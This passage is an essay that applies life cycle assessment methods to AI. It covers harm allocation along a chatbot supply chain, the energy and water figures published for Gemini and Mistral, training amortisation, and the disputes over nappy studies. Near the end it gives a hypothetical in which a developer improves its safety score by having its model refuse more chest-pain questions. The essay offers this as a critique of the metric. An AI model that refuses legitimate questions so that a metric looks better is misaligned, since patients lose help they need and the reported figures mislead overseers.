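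Blanca Gallego and Manfred Lenzen proposed a compromise in *A consistent input–output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility* (2005). In their scheme, each company in a supply chain keeps part of the responsibility for a burden and passes the rest to its customer, and the final consumer takes what is left. The shares add up to 100%. If each company kept half, A would keep 50 of the patient's 100 and pass 50 to B, which would keep 25 and pass 25 to C.

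In environmental accounting, it makes sense for the final consumer to take a share, because that person bought something and benefited from it. But the chatbot's consumer is the patient, so the chain would have to stop at C, which would keep the last 25. Passing on a fixed half also makes the shares depend on how many companies are in the chain. If B sold the chatbot through a subsidiary, C's share would fall to 12.5 and B's group would carry 37.5. A could cut B's share by selling through a middleman. Lenzen and three colleagues proposed in 2007 that the share a company keeps should depend on how much value it adds, so that splitting one company into two would not change what the others carry.

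### Choosing a rule

How to divide the harm depends largely on what the shares are for. The companies' contributions to the patient's compensation should add up to her loss, but the lists of problems each company should monitor can overlap. A fine meant to prevent further injuries should fall on companies that could help prevent them at a cost that is reasonable given the harm avoided.

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could test. They could have volunteers use the chatbot under all eight combinations of A's flaw, B's warning and C's nurse being present or absent, to see whether the warning really is useless without the nurse. If the warning alone prevented half of the delays, its absence would matter much more than in the example. Researchers could also test Laufer and colleagues' prediction when the EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027.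 If model developers then do less safety work for regulated uses, such as screening job applicants, but not for similar unregulated ones, that would be good evidence that the rules had backfired. Researchers would need access to the developers' testing records.

They would also have to decide how many customers to include when comparing costs. Suppose A could fix its model for €2 million, while B and C could protect their own members for €50,000. Anyone assessing only this chatbot would tell B and C to act. But if 1,000 other chatbots had the same flaw and each cost €50,000 to protect, protecting them all would cost about €50 million, far more than having A fix the model once.

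## A measured example: the environmental footprint of AI models

The example of A, B and C uses invented numbers because nobody has counted the real injuries from symptom chatbots. Electricity is easier to measure because data centres have meters. Researchers also apply life cycle assessment (LCA) directly to AI's use of energy, water and materials, so we can see how much a real result changes when the boundary moves.

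### What one Gemini prompt uses

In August 2025 Google published figures for Gemini, its AI assistant. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) estimates that the median text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about what a television uses in nine seconds. A narrower method in the same paper, closer to that of earlier studies, gives 0.10 watt-hours.

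| Where the electricity goes | Full method (Wh) | Narrow method (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 | – |
| Spare machines waiting for a surge in demand | 0.02 | – |
| Cooling and other data-centre overheads | 0.02 | – |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The boundary explains only part of this gap. The narrow method also used data from only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, to imitate a laboratory test on busy machines. This is why the AI chips have two different figures. Across all the data centres, widening the boundary raises the total from 0.14 to 0.24 watt-hours, or by about 70%.

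Even the full method leaves out the user's phone, the internet connection to Google, data storage and training. Elsworth and colleagues exclude the phone and the connection because Google does not control them. They leave training, which Google does control, to future work.

Google's median figure also can't be used to estimate total energy use. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that average, and reports the figure for the model that handles the middle prompt. This describes a typical user's experience reasonably well, but it can be far from the average across all prompts. If nine prompts in ten went to a model that used 0.2 watt-hours and the tenth went to one that used 10, the median would be 0.2 watt-hours and the average 1.18. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* gave Google a B-minus,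 criticizing it for publishing no totals and not explaining what a median query represents.

The Decoder made a similar objection to the television comparison, since the environmental impact comes from billions of prompts. Elsworth and colleagues report that emissions per prompt fell 44-fold in a year. Yet Google's total emissions rose 18% in one year, to roughly 14.5 million tons, according to Latitude Media's *The rise of hyperscaler efficiency washing*. A company can cut the emissions from each answer and still emit more overall if it gives many more answers and builds more data centres.

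### Why Mistral's figures are so much higher

A month before Google, the French developer Mistral published an LCA of its model Mistral Large 2. According to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), generating a 400-token answer with its assistant emits 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. This is more than 30 times Google's figure for emissions, and Mistral's figure for water consumption is about 170 times Google's.

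| | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Functional unit | The median text prompt, of unstated length | A 400-token answer |
| Carbon from electricity | Credits the company for clean power it buys | Reflects the local grid |
| Water | Evaporation at data centres | Upstream water as well |
| Carbon per unit | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water per unit | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |

Much of the difference in carbon comes from how the companies account for electricity. Google multiplied its energy use by 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, a "market-based" figure that credits it for buying clean power. The "location-based" figure, which excludes those purchases, was 345 grams. With that figure and the same 0.01 grams for hardware, a Gemini prompt would emit about 0.09 grams, roughly a twelfth of what Mistral's answer emits.

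Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, whose earlier estimates Google cites, both objected to the market-based figure, according to PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information*. Ren also objected that Google compared its water figure, which covers only data centres, with his estimate, which included the water used to generate electricity. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, defends Google against some of the coverage. He calculates that Ren's objection to the comparison implies about 1.62 millilitres of water per prompt, or 32 drops instead of five. That would cut the gap with Mistral from about 170-fold to 28-fold.

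Answer length may explain some of the remaining gap. If the median Gemini answer had 200 tokens and emissions were proportional to length, a Gemini answer as long as Mistral's would emit twice as much, and the gap in carbon would fall to a factor of about six. But some of the difference is probably real. *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions* notes that Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, and Mistral found that a model's impact is roughly proportional to its size. Google uses some small models and designs others so that only part of the network runs for each prompt. It also makes its own chips and processes many prompts together. Nobody outside Google can say how much each factor matters, because the company has not published the length of the median answer or the size of the model that produces it.

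Energy estimates for the same model can differ widely depending on the method. Elsworth and colleagues compare two benchmarks of Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters. One implies about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour, and the other about 3,600. They also cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours. Altman did not say what this figure included, so it may not be comparable with Google's 0.24 watt-hours, even though the two are close.

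The G7 countries are trying to make such figures easier to compare. The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (May 2026) lists only Google and Mistral under company reports. The standards and tools it lists differ in scope. For example, a standard from two telecommunications bodies covers the full life cycle, while the EcoLogits calculator leaves out training, networks and users' devices.

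California's law SB 253 draws the boundary at the company. It requires businesses with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions, starting in November 2026 with Scope 1 and Scope 2. Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had engaged a carbon-accounting firm and OpenAI was coordinating with its data-centre partners. If a developer rents its computers, however, much of the electricity may count under the data-centre owner's Scope 2 and the developer's Scope 3, which the first reports need not cover. Customers also could not use a company's total to choose between its models.

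### Spreading training over a model's use

Neither company's per-answer figure includes training. A developer trains a model once and may use it for years, so an assessor who wants to include training must divide its emissions among the model's answers, a step called amortisation.

The amount to divide depends on the boundary. BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters that an international research project released in 2022. Sasha Luccioni and two colleagues estimated its emissions that year. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, show how the total grows:

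| What the assessor includes | Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent |
|---|---|
| Electricity the chips used for computation in the final training run | 24.7 |
| Plus idle machines and shared infrastructure | 39.3 |
| Plus manufacturing the hardware | 50.5 |
| Plus experiments, failed runs and evaluation | 123.8 |

Counting the machines' idle time and manufacture roughly doubled the first figure, and counting the whole project multiplied it by five.

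Bashir and colleagues, who work at Amazon, start from a simple formula:

training emissions per answer = total training emissions ÷ number of answers over the model's lifetime

When a model comes out, nobody knows how many answers it will give. Of the five well-known models studied, the four that companies had already retired or replaced had lasted between 13 and 25 months. Suppose training A's model emitted 12,000 tonnes, the model gives a billion answers a month, and each answer emits 0.5 grams.

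| Assumed lifetime | Training per answer | Use per answer | Total per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.0 g | 0.5 g | 1.5 g |
| 24 months | 0.5 g | 0.5 g | 1.0 g |

If a rival's model emits 1.2 grams per answer, A's model is cleaner only under the second assumption, so A has a reason to assume 24 months. If it then retires the model after 12 months, it will have assigned only 6,000 of the 12,000 tonnes to answers. Bashir and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious estimate, revising it at least once a year, and spreading any unassigned emissions over the answers the model gave. That would correct the record, but too late for a customer who had already chosen A because of the lower figure.

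Bashir and colleagues find that such choices can change a model's reported emissions per request tenfold. The boundary can multiply BLOOM's training emissions by five, and the assumed lifetime can double the result. They also consider the functional unit. A one-word classification and a long conversation both count as one request, but their energy use can differ by a factor of 6 to 25. Multiplying all three factors gives a factor of 60 to 250, and they conclude that two defensible reports on one model could differ more than a hundredfold. However, part of that gap is a real difference between short and long requests, so tenfold seems the better estimate of how much method alone can change the reported figure.

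The effect of leaving out training depends mostly on how heavily a model is used. Using plausible values for a large model, Bashir and colleagues calculate that training accounts for 94% to 99% of emissions per request at 10 million requests a day, but only 6% to 25% at 2.5 billion. Google's omission may therefore be fairly small for a popular assistant, but the same omission would miss nearly all the emissions of a model that few people use.

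Customers can't easily check, because no developer of a leading model discloses how many tokens the model will process in its lifetime. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper for companies that buy AI services, considers a firm that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. Training accounts for between 32% and 56% of the firm's footprint, depending on the lifetime token count assumed.

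Mistral's report also leaves it unclear whether its figure for training includes use. It gives 20,400 tonnes as the footprint of training Mistral Large 2, but describes this as the impact "after 18 months of usage". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the report the best data available but complained that it did not separate the energy for training from the energy for use. If the whole 20,400 tonnes came from training, the model would have to give about 18 billion 400-token answers for its use to emit as much.

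Like other attributional figures, an amortised figure can mislead someone who wants to reduce emissions. Doubling the number of answers halves the training emissions assigned to each answer but increases total emissions.

### When one model trains another

Developers often make a small model by training it on the output of a larger "teacher" model, a process called distillation. Elsworth and colleagues say that Google makes its efficient Gemini Flash models this way. If Google included training in its figure for a prompt that Flash answers, it would have to decide whether to count some of the teacher's training too.

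Suppose that training a teacher emits 10,000 tonnes and the teacher gives users 10 billion answers. The student's own training emits 600 tonnes, including emissions from the electricity the teacher used to write training examples, and the student gives users 90 billion answers.

| How to divide the teacher's training | Student's share of the 10,000 tonnes | Student's total training emissions per answer |
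|---|---|---|
| The teacher's users carry all of it | 0 | 0.007 g |
| By output, if 5% of the teacher's text went to the student | 500 | 0.012 g |
| By the number of answers each model gives users | 9,000 | 0.107 g |
| The student carries all of it, because the company built the teacher for this purpose | 10,000 | 0.118 g |

The highest result is almost 18 times the lowest, although the physical emissions are the same in every row. Dividing by the number of answers seems fairest when one company makes both models for its users, because users of both models benefit from the teacher and the company can count the answers. Dividing by output is easy to measure but probably assigns too small a share of the emissions to the student, because a small amount of text may account for most of what it learned.

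The problem is harder when the models belong to different companies. If company B trained a small model on answers bought from company A, it would not know how many answers A's model would give in total. A could publish its training emissions per million tokens sold, as a steelmaker can tell a carmaker the emissions per tonne of steel.

Bashir and colleagues describe a similar problem with fine-tuning. If thousands of firms adapt Llama 3 and each reports all the emissions from its original training, the same emissions are counted thousands of times. If neither the firms nor Meta report them, they aren't counted at all. The ISO rules for shared burdens don't help much, because nobody can observe all the use of an open model and firms won't disclose their revenue from it. Bashir and colleagues suggest that the original developer alone could report the training emissions, that it could publish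 an amount per download or per request, or that each firm could declare a share and explain its method. They know of no agreed convention.

A company can decide whether to distil a model without settling any of this. If the teacher emits 1 gram per answer and the student 0.1 grams, using the student for those 90 billion answers saves 81,000 tonnes, far more than the 600 tonnes emitted in training the student. This assumes people would otherwise have asked the teacher the same questions. If most of them ask only because the student is cheap, the saving could be much smaller, or emissions could rise.

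### Where recent studies draw the line

Two French studies from 2026 show how much an AI model's measured footprint depends on where researchers draw the boundary. Each examines a seven-billion-parameter model trained largely or entirely on France's low-carbon electricity.

Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, count everything from preparing the data to checking the trained model, and arrive at 21.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. They stop there partly because Lucie is open, so unknown people can reuse and modify it in ways that no single assessment could follow. They also lacked data on its use, but that gap should be temporary, and they plan to include use in a second version.

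They leave out failed runs and early experiments. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) includes them, using logs of 3,534 training runs for the most novel parts of Moshi, a spoken-conversation model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Designing and tuning the model took 71% of the computation. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14%, and safety checks and experiments to confirm which parts of the design mattered together took 11%. The final training runs took less than 4%.

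Moshi's reported total is 319 tonnes, about 15 times Lucie's. Counting only the final runs would have put it under 13 tonnes, less than Lucie's. Most of the gap comes from counting the research, but someone who read only the two totals could easily conclude that Moshi was the wasteful model.

Moshi's ratio would be a poor guide to other models, though, because Kyutai was a new laboratory building a new kind of system. For Moshi's main component, the total computation was about 40 times that of the final training, but for the fairly standard language model it started from, it was only 6.5 times. López-Rauhut and colleagues also leave out data collection and everything after release.

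Smaller choices also matter. Léobet and colleagues spread the footprint of manufacturing Lucie's servers over ten years, while the Moshi study assumes hardware lasts four. Using four years for the servers would raise Lucie's total to about 27 tonnes. Lucie's water figure of 76 cubic metres covers only the supercomputer site. Generating the electricity would consume roughly 450 cubic metres more at the French average that Léobet and colleagues cite. The boundary also excludes the benefit of the supercomputer's waste heat, which helps to warm the equivalent of about 1,500 new homes.

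Researchers don't agree on what an AI life cycle includes. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026) reviewed 61 works published between 2019 and 2025 and found that some used the term only for training and use, while others also included data, buildings and hardware. The review divided the life cycle into eight stages and counted how many works covered each:

| Stage | Works |
|---|---|
| Use | 36 |
| Final training | 31 |
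| Building data centres and other infrastructure | 25 |
| Manufacturing hardware | 20 |
| Experiments | 8 |
| Disposal | 8 |
| Creating datasets | 5 |
| Adapting the trained model, including distillation | 0 |

The zero means that no work treated adaptation as a separate stage, although some may have included it under training. Readers therefore can't assume that a paper with "life cycle" in its title includes the experiments behind a model, or its teacher model, in the total.

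The boundary could also extend well beyond the computers. López-Rauhut and colleagues measure only the direct effects of building and running AI, which they distinguish from changes in the industries that use it and in how people live. Carbone 4, the consultancy that carried out Mistral's assessment, argues in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* for including what customers do with AI. If a model helped an oil company find a new field, for instance, the emissions from burning that oil could far exceed those from the model's electricity. To count those emissions, an assessor would have to estimate how much of the oil the company would have found anyway.

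### Harms that have no common unit

López-Rauhut and colleagues report separate totals for Moshi's energy, carbon, water and minerals, because reducing one can increase another. Most of the water in their estimate was used to cool power stations rather than the data centre, which supports Ren's complaint about Google's figure. They also estimated what Moshi's footprint would have been if Kyutai had developed it elsewhere. France and Sweden have low-carbon electricity, but their nuclear and hydroelectric plants consume a lot of water. Poland relies on coal and gas, so its electricity emits far more carbon but consumes less water. Which country would be best depends on how much water it is worth using to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the answer may be different in a dry region.

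Even converting greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide equivalent requires choosing a period over which to compare their warming. Mistral uses 100 years. A shorter period would give more weight to methane, which traps a lot of heat but doesn't stay in the air for long.

No similar conversion exists between a patient's damaged heart, a data labeller's trauma and a wrongly refused loan. An assessor could assign points to each and publish a total, but the choice of points might decide the result. Suppose chatbot X leads to two serious injuries and 30 leaks of private medical records, while chatbot Y leads to three serious injuries and five leaks. X is safer only if one injury is worse than 25 leaks. More accurate counts wouldn't show how many leaks are as bad as an injury. An assessor can still publish the counts and the 25-leak threshold, so that patients and regulators can see what they would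 have to believe to prefer X.

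## What life cycle assessment can and cannot teach AI assessors

Publishing the counts helps only if people trust them, and life cycle assessment (LCA) lost a good deal of trust in its early public disputes. Around 1990 in the United States, two detailed studies reached opposite conclusions about whether disposable or cloth nappies were better for the environment. Procter & Gamble, which makes disposables, had paid for one, and a trade association of firms that launder and deliver cloth nappies had paid for the other.

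### Two studies of the same nappies

*Disposable versus Reusable Diapers* (1990), written by Arthur D. Little for Procter & Gamble, concluded that neither kind was clearly better in every environmental category, but calculated that cloth used more than three times as much energy and six times as much water. *Diapers* (Lehrburger, Mullen and Jones, 1991), written for diaper laundries, concluded that cloth was better overall and that disposables used 70% more energy.

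The studies used different units, a week of nappies and 1,000 changes. Arthur D. Little assumed 6.4 changes a day, which makes it possible to compare them:

| Energy per nappy change | Disposable | Cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur D. Little | 520 Btu | 1,760 Btu |
| Lehrburger and colleagues | 3,460 Btu | 2,030 Btu |

A Btu, or British thermal unit, is roughly the energy from burning a match. The two figures for cloth differ by only about 15%, even though the studies made different assumptions about washing. Nearly all the disagreement is about the disposable nappy, where one estimate is more than six times the other.

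Lehrburger and colleagues attribute the gap to where each study drew its boundary. Both studies counted fuel and electricity, but theirs also counted the energy in the oil and gas that become the nappy's plastic. That explains only about a fifth of the gap, because burning those raw materials would release about 570 Btu per nappy. Lehrburger and colleagues also say that Arthur D. Little left out steps such as making the plastics, and may have subtracted the energy that paper mills get from burning their own wood waste. Arthur D. Little's flow charts do include the plastics, so an outsider can't tell how much each choice mattered. But the ranking clearly depends on how much of the disposable's manufacture the assessor counts.

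The ranking on water use depended on how often parents flushed. Lehrburger and colleagues assumed that half of parents would empty a dirty disposable diaper into the toilet and flush before throwing it away, although they said few actually did. On that assumption, 1,000 changes used 1,980 gallons with disposables and 1,377 with cloth diapers from a laundry service. Without any flushing, the figures are about 1,230 and 1,300, so disposables use slightly less.

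Funding did not always predict a study's conclusion. Meadows (1990) wrote that a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had also found that cloth used more water and energy than disposables. Analysts using the same data also disagreed. According to Natural Life magazine, consultants hired by the Women's Environmental Network re-examined the data in Arthur D. Little's study and a German one, and concluded that disposables used three times as much energy as cloth.

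### Cups, wrappers and the attorneys general

There was a similar argument about disposable cups. In *Paper Versus Polystyrene* (1991), Hocking calculated that making a paper cup took about 12 times as much steam and 36 times as much electricity as making a foam one. A later table accompanying the teaching case *The Procter & Gamble Company* uses Hocking's data but counts only the energy that manufacturers buy. In that table, the two cups need about the same amount of heat, and the paper cup needs 13 times as much electricity. Part of the change probably comes from leaving out the steam that paper mills make by burning bark, though the cups' weights also differ between the two versions. Hocking left out reusable cups, but said that one would probably do less damage per drink if it lasted long enough.

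Sometimes people applied a sound calculation to the wrong product. When McDonald's replaced its foam boxes with paper wrappers in 1990, critics cited a study in which foam took 30% less energy than paperboard. The Christian Science Monitor's *Impact Studies Rouse Debate* explains that the new wrapper was not paperboard and weighed a third as much. If energy is proportional to weight, the wrapper needs about half as much energy as the foam box. Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund redid the study for the wrapper and found it better than foam on energy, air emissions, water pollution and solid waste.

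B would make the same mistake if it relied on A's results for a model with a filter but bought the model without one.

Eleven US state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, issued a report on environmental claims in May 1991 (Los Angeles Times, *Final Report On Green Advertising Issued*, 1991). They had concluded that "no reliable and meaningful methodology exists" for assessing a product's whole life (quoted in the Cato Institute's *Bossy States Censor Green Ads*). *Guiding the Green Revolution* (Luehr, 1992) reports that they told companies not to base claims on life cycle studies until there were standards.

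The Cato Institute objected that businesses had used LCA for years, which is a fair point about private use. A manufacturer comparing two of its own designs can keep the boundary the same and has little reason to fool itself. A shopper reading an advertisement can't check how the comparison was made. Similarly, an AI developer can learn a lot by running the same safety test on each new version of its model, even if the test is too narrow to support a public claim that the model is safer than a rival's.

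### The rules that followed

ISO published its first LCA standard in 1997. Its rules, and related ones that followed, address most of the problems with the nappy and cup assessments, with mixed success.

LCA requires assessors to state a study's goal first, which has made studies easier to interpret. If A had to do the same, "we assessed the model's safety" would be too vague. A could instead say that it tested the March version, without any customer's instructions, to decide whether to sell it to health firms. B would then know that the test did not cover its chatbot. One weakness is that assessors may revise the scope as they learn more, so an honest correction can look just like a convenient one. AI developers could avoid this by registering their plans with an outside body before testing, as medical researchers do for trials, and dating every later change.

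**Assessors should justify every exclusion.** Arthur D. Little ignored components that made up less than 5% of a nappy's weight, and noted that the packaging of disposables had only recently fallen below that level. Lehrburger and colleagues left out transport and the manufacture of detergent, which made cloth look better. They also counted the water for growing cotton but not for growing trees, which made cloth look worse and which they admitted was probably unfair. An AI developer could publish a similar list, such as languages it did not test and customers' modifications it did not examine, with the likely effect of each gap. The rule only works for omissions that assessors know about, so it did not stop them from overlooking business services.

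**Testing the result under other boundaries and assumptions** has probably worked best. In 2005 the Environment Agency's *Life Cycle Assessment of Disposable and Reusable Nappies in the UK* found no significant overall difference between the two kinds. In a 2008 update, Aumônier, Collins and Garrett estimated that disposable nappies for one child caused about 550 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, and cloth nappies about 570 kg. But the figure for cloth fell by 40% if parents washed full loads, dried the nappies outdoors and reused them for a second child. It rose by 43% if they tumble-dried everything. So the useful advice for parents was about how to wash and dry cloth nappies.

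For the symptom chatbot, an assessor could vary whether B's instructions are present, whether the patient's first message is vague, and whether C has a nurse on call. Five such choices with two options each make 32 versions of the test, so the assessor would do best to start with the choices most likely to reverse the result.

**Public comparisons should have an outside review first.** ISO requires a review panel for any study that publicly claims one product is better than, or equal to, a competitor's. In AI, a panel might include a rival developer, an emergency doctor and a patients' group, and would check A's claim before A could advertise it. The British study's advisory board was partly balanced in this way, with members from Procter & Gamble, the Women's Environmental Network and the reusable-nappy business. American supporters of cloth still called the study seriously flawed, according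 to ABC News' *The Diaper Debate*. ISO's panel also checks only the method and the data, and does not judge the goal. If A asked only whether its model gives better answers than a rival's, reviewers could approve the study without asking whether patients understand those answers.

**AI assessors could agree on rules for each type of product.** Industries and certification bodies write "product category rules", which set the functional unit, the boundary and how to divide shared burdens. Such rules would have been useful when Google and Mistral published their footprints per answer. Rules for symptom chatbots might require every developer to count delays per bout of illness, begin some tests with a vague message, and follow real users until they decide what to do. The rules make similar products easier to compare. However, different bodies sometimes write different rules for the same product,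 and rules for one category don't help with a choice between categories, so C could compare two chatbots' scores and still not know whether either was safer than its nurse line.

ISO standards had existed for more than a decade when *A survey of unresolved problems in life cycle assessment* (Reap, Roman and colleagues, 2008) listed 15 major problems and rated six of them most serious. The six included choosing the functional unit, setting the boundary and allocating shared burdens, the same choices that shaped the nappy dispute. AI assessors should therefore expect such standards to make disagreements easier to locate, but shouldn't count on them to produce a single right answer.

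### Where the comparison breaks down

LCA normally treats burdens as proportional to output, so that twice as many nappies cause twice as much pollution. Harm from AI often isn't proportional. Suppose an emergency department can see 100 patients a night and usually gets 95. Ten health chatbots each send it one person who didn't need to come, and five patients have to wait until morning. Anyone studying one chatbot alone would count 96 patients and no delays. Halving the unnecessary visits would remove all five delays, but an LCA-style average would assign half a delay to each chatbot, implying that only half the delays would be removed.

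Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, argue that harms from AI can come from interactions between parts, or from an accumulation of problems that each seemed minor. They adapt a method from safety engineering called System Theoretic Process Analysis:

1. The analyst lists the losses that matter to the people involved, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
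3. For each control, the analyst asks how using it, failing to use it or using it at the wrong time could create a hazard.
4. The analyst works out what might cause each unsafe action, such as missing feedback.

In the chatbot case, B controls the instructions but may never learn what happened to patients after they closed the app. That missing feedback is a hazard even if every part passes its own test. Unlike LCA, the method includes within its boundary the parts that somebody in the analysis can control. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a construction firm that can put safety fences on the roof it is repairing, but not on the house next door.

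Pollution has thresholds too. A lake may absorb fertiliser for years and then suddenly lose its fish. Consequential LCA studies can model some of these effects, as researchers did when they estimated how ethanol would change world farming. This approach suits harms with known thresholds, such as the number of beds in a hospital, much better than harms from 1,200 AI agents that start working together in a way nobody predicted. For those, an assessor needs a hazard analysis first, and may never get a reliable number.

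LCA has no common unit for different kinds of pollution, so the lack of one for injuries, unfair decisions and catastrophes is a weaker objection. Arthur D. Little added up the pounds of different air pollutants and reported that cloth diapers caused over nine times as much air pollution as disposables. Lehrburger and colleagues objected that a pound of one pollutant may do far more damage than a pound of another. ISO now bars assessors from combining different kinds of damage into a single weighted score in public comparisons. AI developers make the same mistake as Arthur D. Little if they report a total number of "unsafe responses" that counts an insult and a recipe for nerve gas equally. Separate totals can also help people choose according to local conditions. Luehr cites an environmentalist who thought disposables might make sense where water was scarce, and cloth where landfills were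 filling up.

Misuse is harder than pollution to fit into life cycle assessment (LCA), because attackers deliberately look for the prompts that testers missed. If testers try 1,000 prompts and one gets past the filter, they will report a failure rate of 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time and share it with others. LCA does already have to predict what people will do, such as whether they tumble-dry their nappies, and an assessor can count the harm from misuse without dividing the blame between the criminal and the developer. Average behaviour is a reasonable guide to laundry because parents don't change how they wash nappies to defeat a study, but it is a poor guide to crime. Tests for misuse therefore need people who are trying to break the system.

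LCA is least useful for rare disasters. It usually covers normal operation, and you can learn little about one terrible event from an average over many units of service. Suppose a model gives a billion answers a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, or one for every ten million answers, but in any actual year the toll will be either zero or a million. The expected toll is also no more reliable than the guessed probability, and an error in that guess could outweigh every other harm in the assessment.

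It seems better to report disasters separately than to include a rough estimate of them in the assessment, though someone could object that leaving them out treats their probability as zero. Nuclear regulators, for instance, consider a power station's routine releases apart from its chance of a severe accident. A regulator could similarly use LCA's methods for A's everyday harms and set a separate limit on dangerous abilities that would apply however many helpful answers A gave.

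### Who decides what counts as an impact

Jacob Metcalf and colleagues raise a more basic problem in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), which draws on the history of impact assessments in other fields. They argue that people construct "impacts", rather than simply counting harms, when they decide what to measure, who must measure it and who can demand changes as a result. A company with too much control over those decisions may choose measures that suit its own organisation but are far removed from the harms people suffer.

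The nappy dispute illustrates this argument. Lehrburger's first report for the laundries concentrated on solid waste, where cloth has its biggest advantage. Procter & Gamble's consultants added energy and water, along with nappy rash and the value of parents' time. They estimated that disposables cost $10.31 a week and cloth cost $7.47. Counting washing time at $6 an hour raised the cost of cloth to $16.92. Neither cloth figure is wrong, so which nappy is cheaper depends on whether the assessor counts a parent's time.

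A could do something similar with its model. Suppose it measures safety as the number of bad answers per thousand questions. It could improve its score by refusing more questions about chest pain, and patients who gave up and went to bed would not be counted. Metcalf and colleagues want affected communities and several kinds of experts to help choose measures that stay as close as possible to the harms people experience.

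That won't remove the disagreements. Patients may want a chatbot that answers more questions, while emergency doctors want one that sends fewer people to hospital. Affected people also may not know about a harm, such as when lenders share a model that rejects the same borrower everywhere. And a measure isn't arbitrary just because people constructed it, since carbon dioxide warms the planet whichever accounting rules a company prefers. But the argument does reveal a gap in the ISO safeguards. They can make a developer explain its boundary, but they don't give anyone else the power to move it. A health regulator could fill part of that gap by letting patients, nurses and data labellers add harms to the list before A and B run their tests. A and B would then have to report on each one or explain why they could not.
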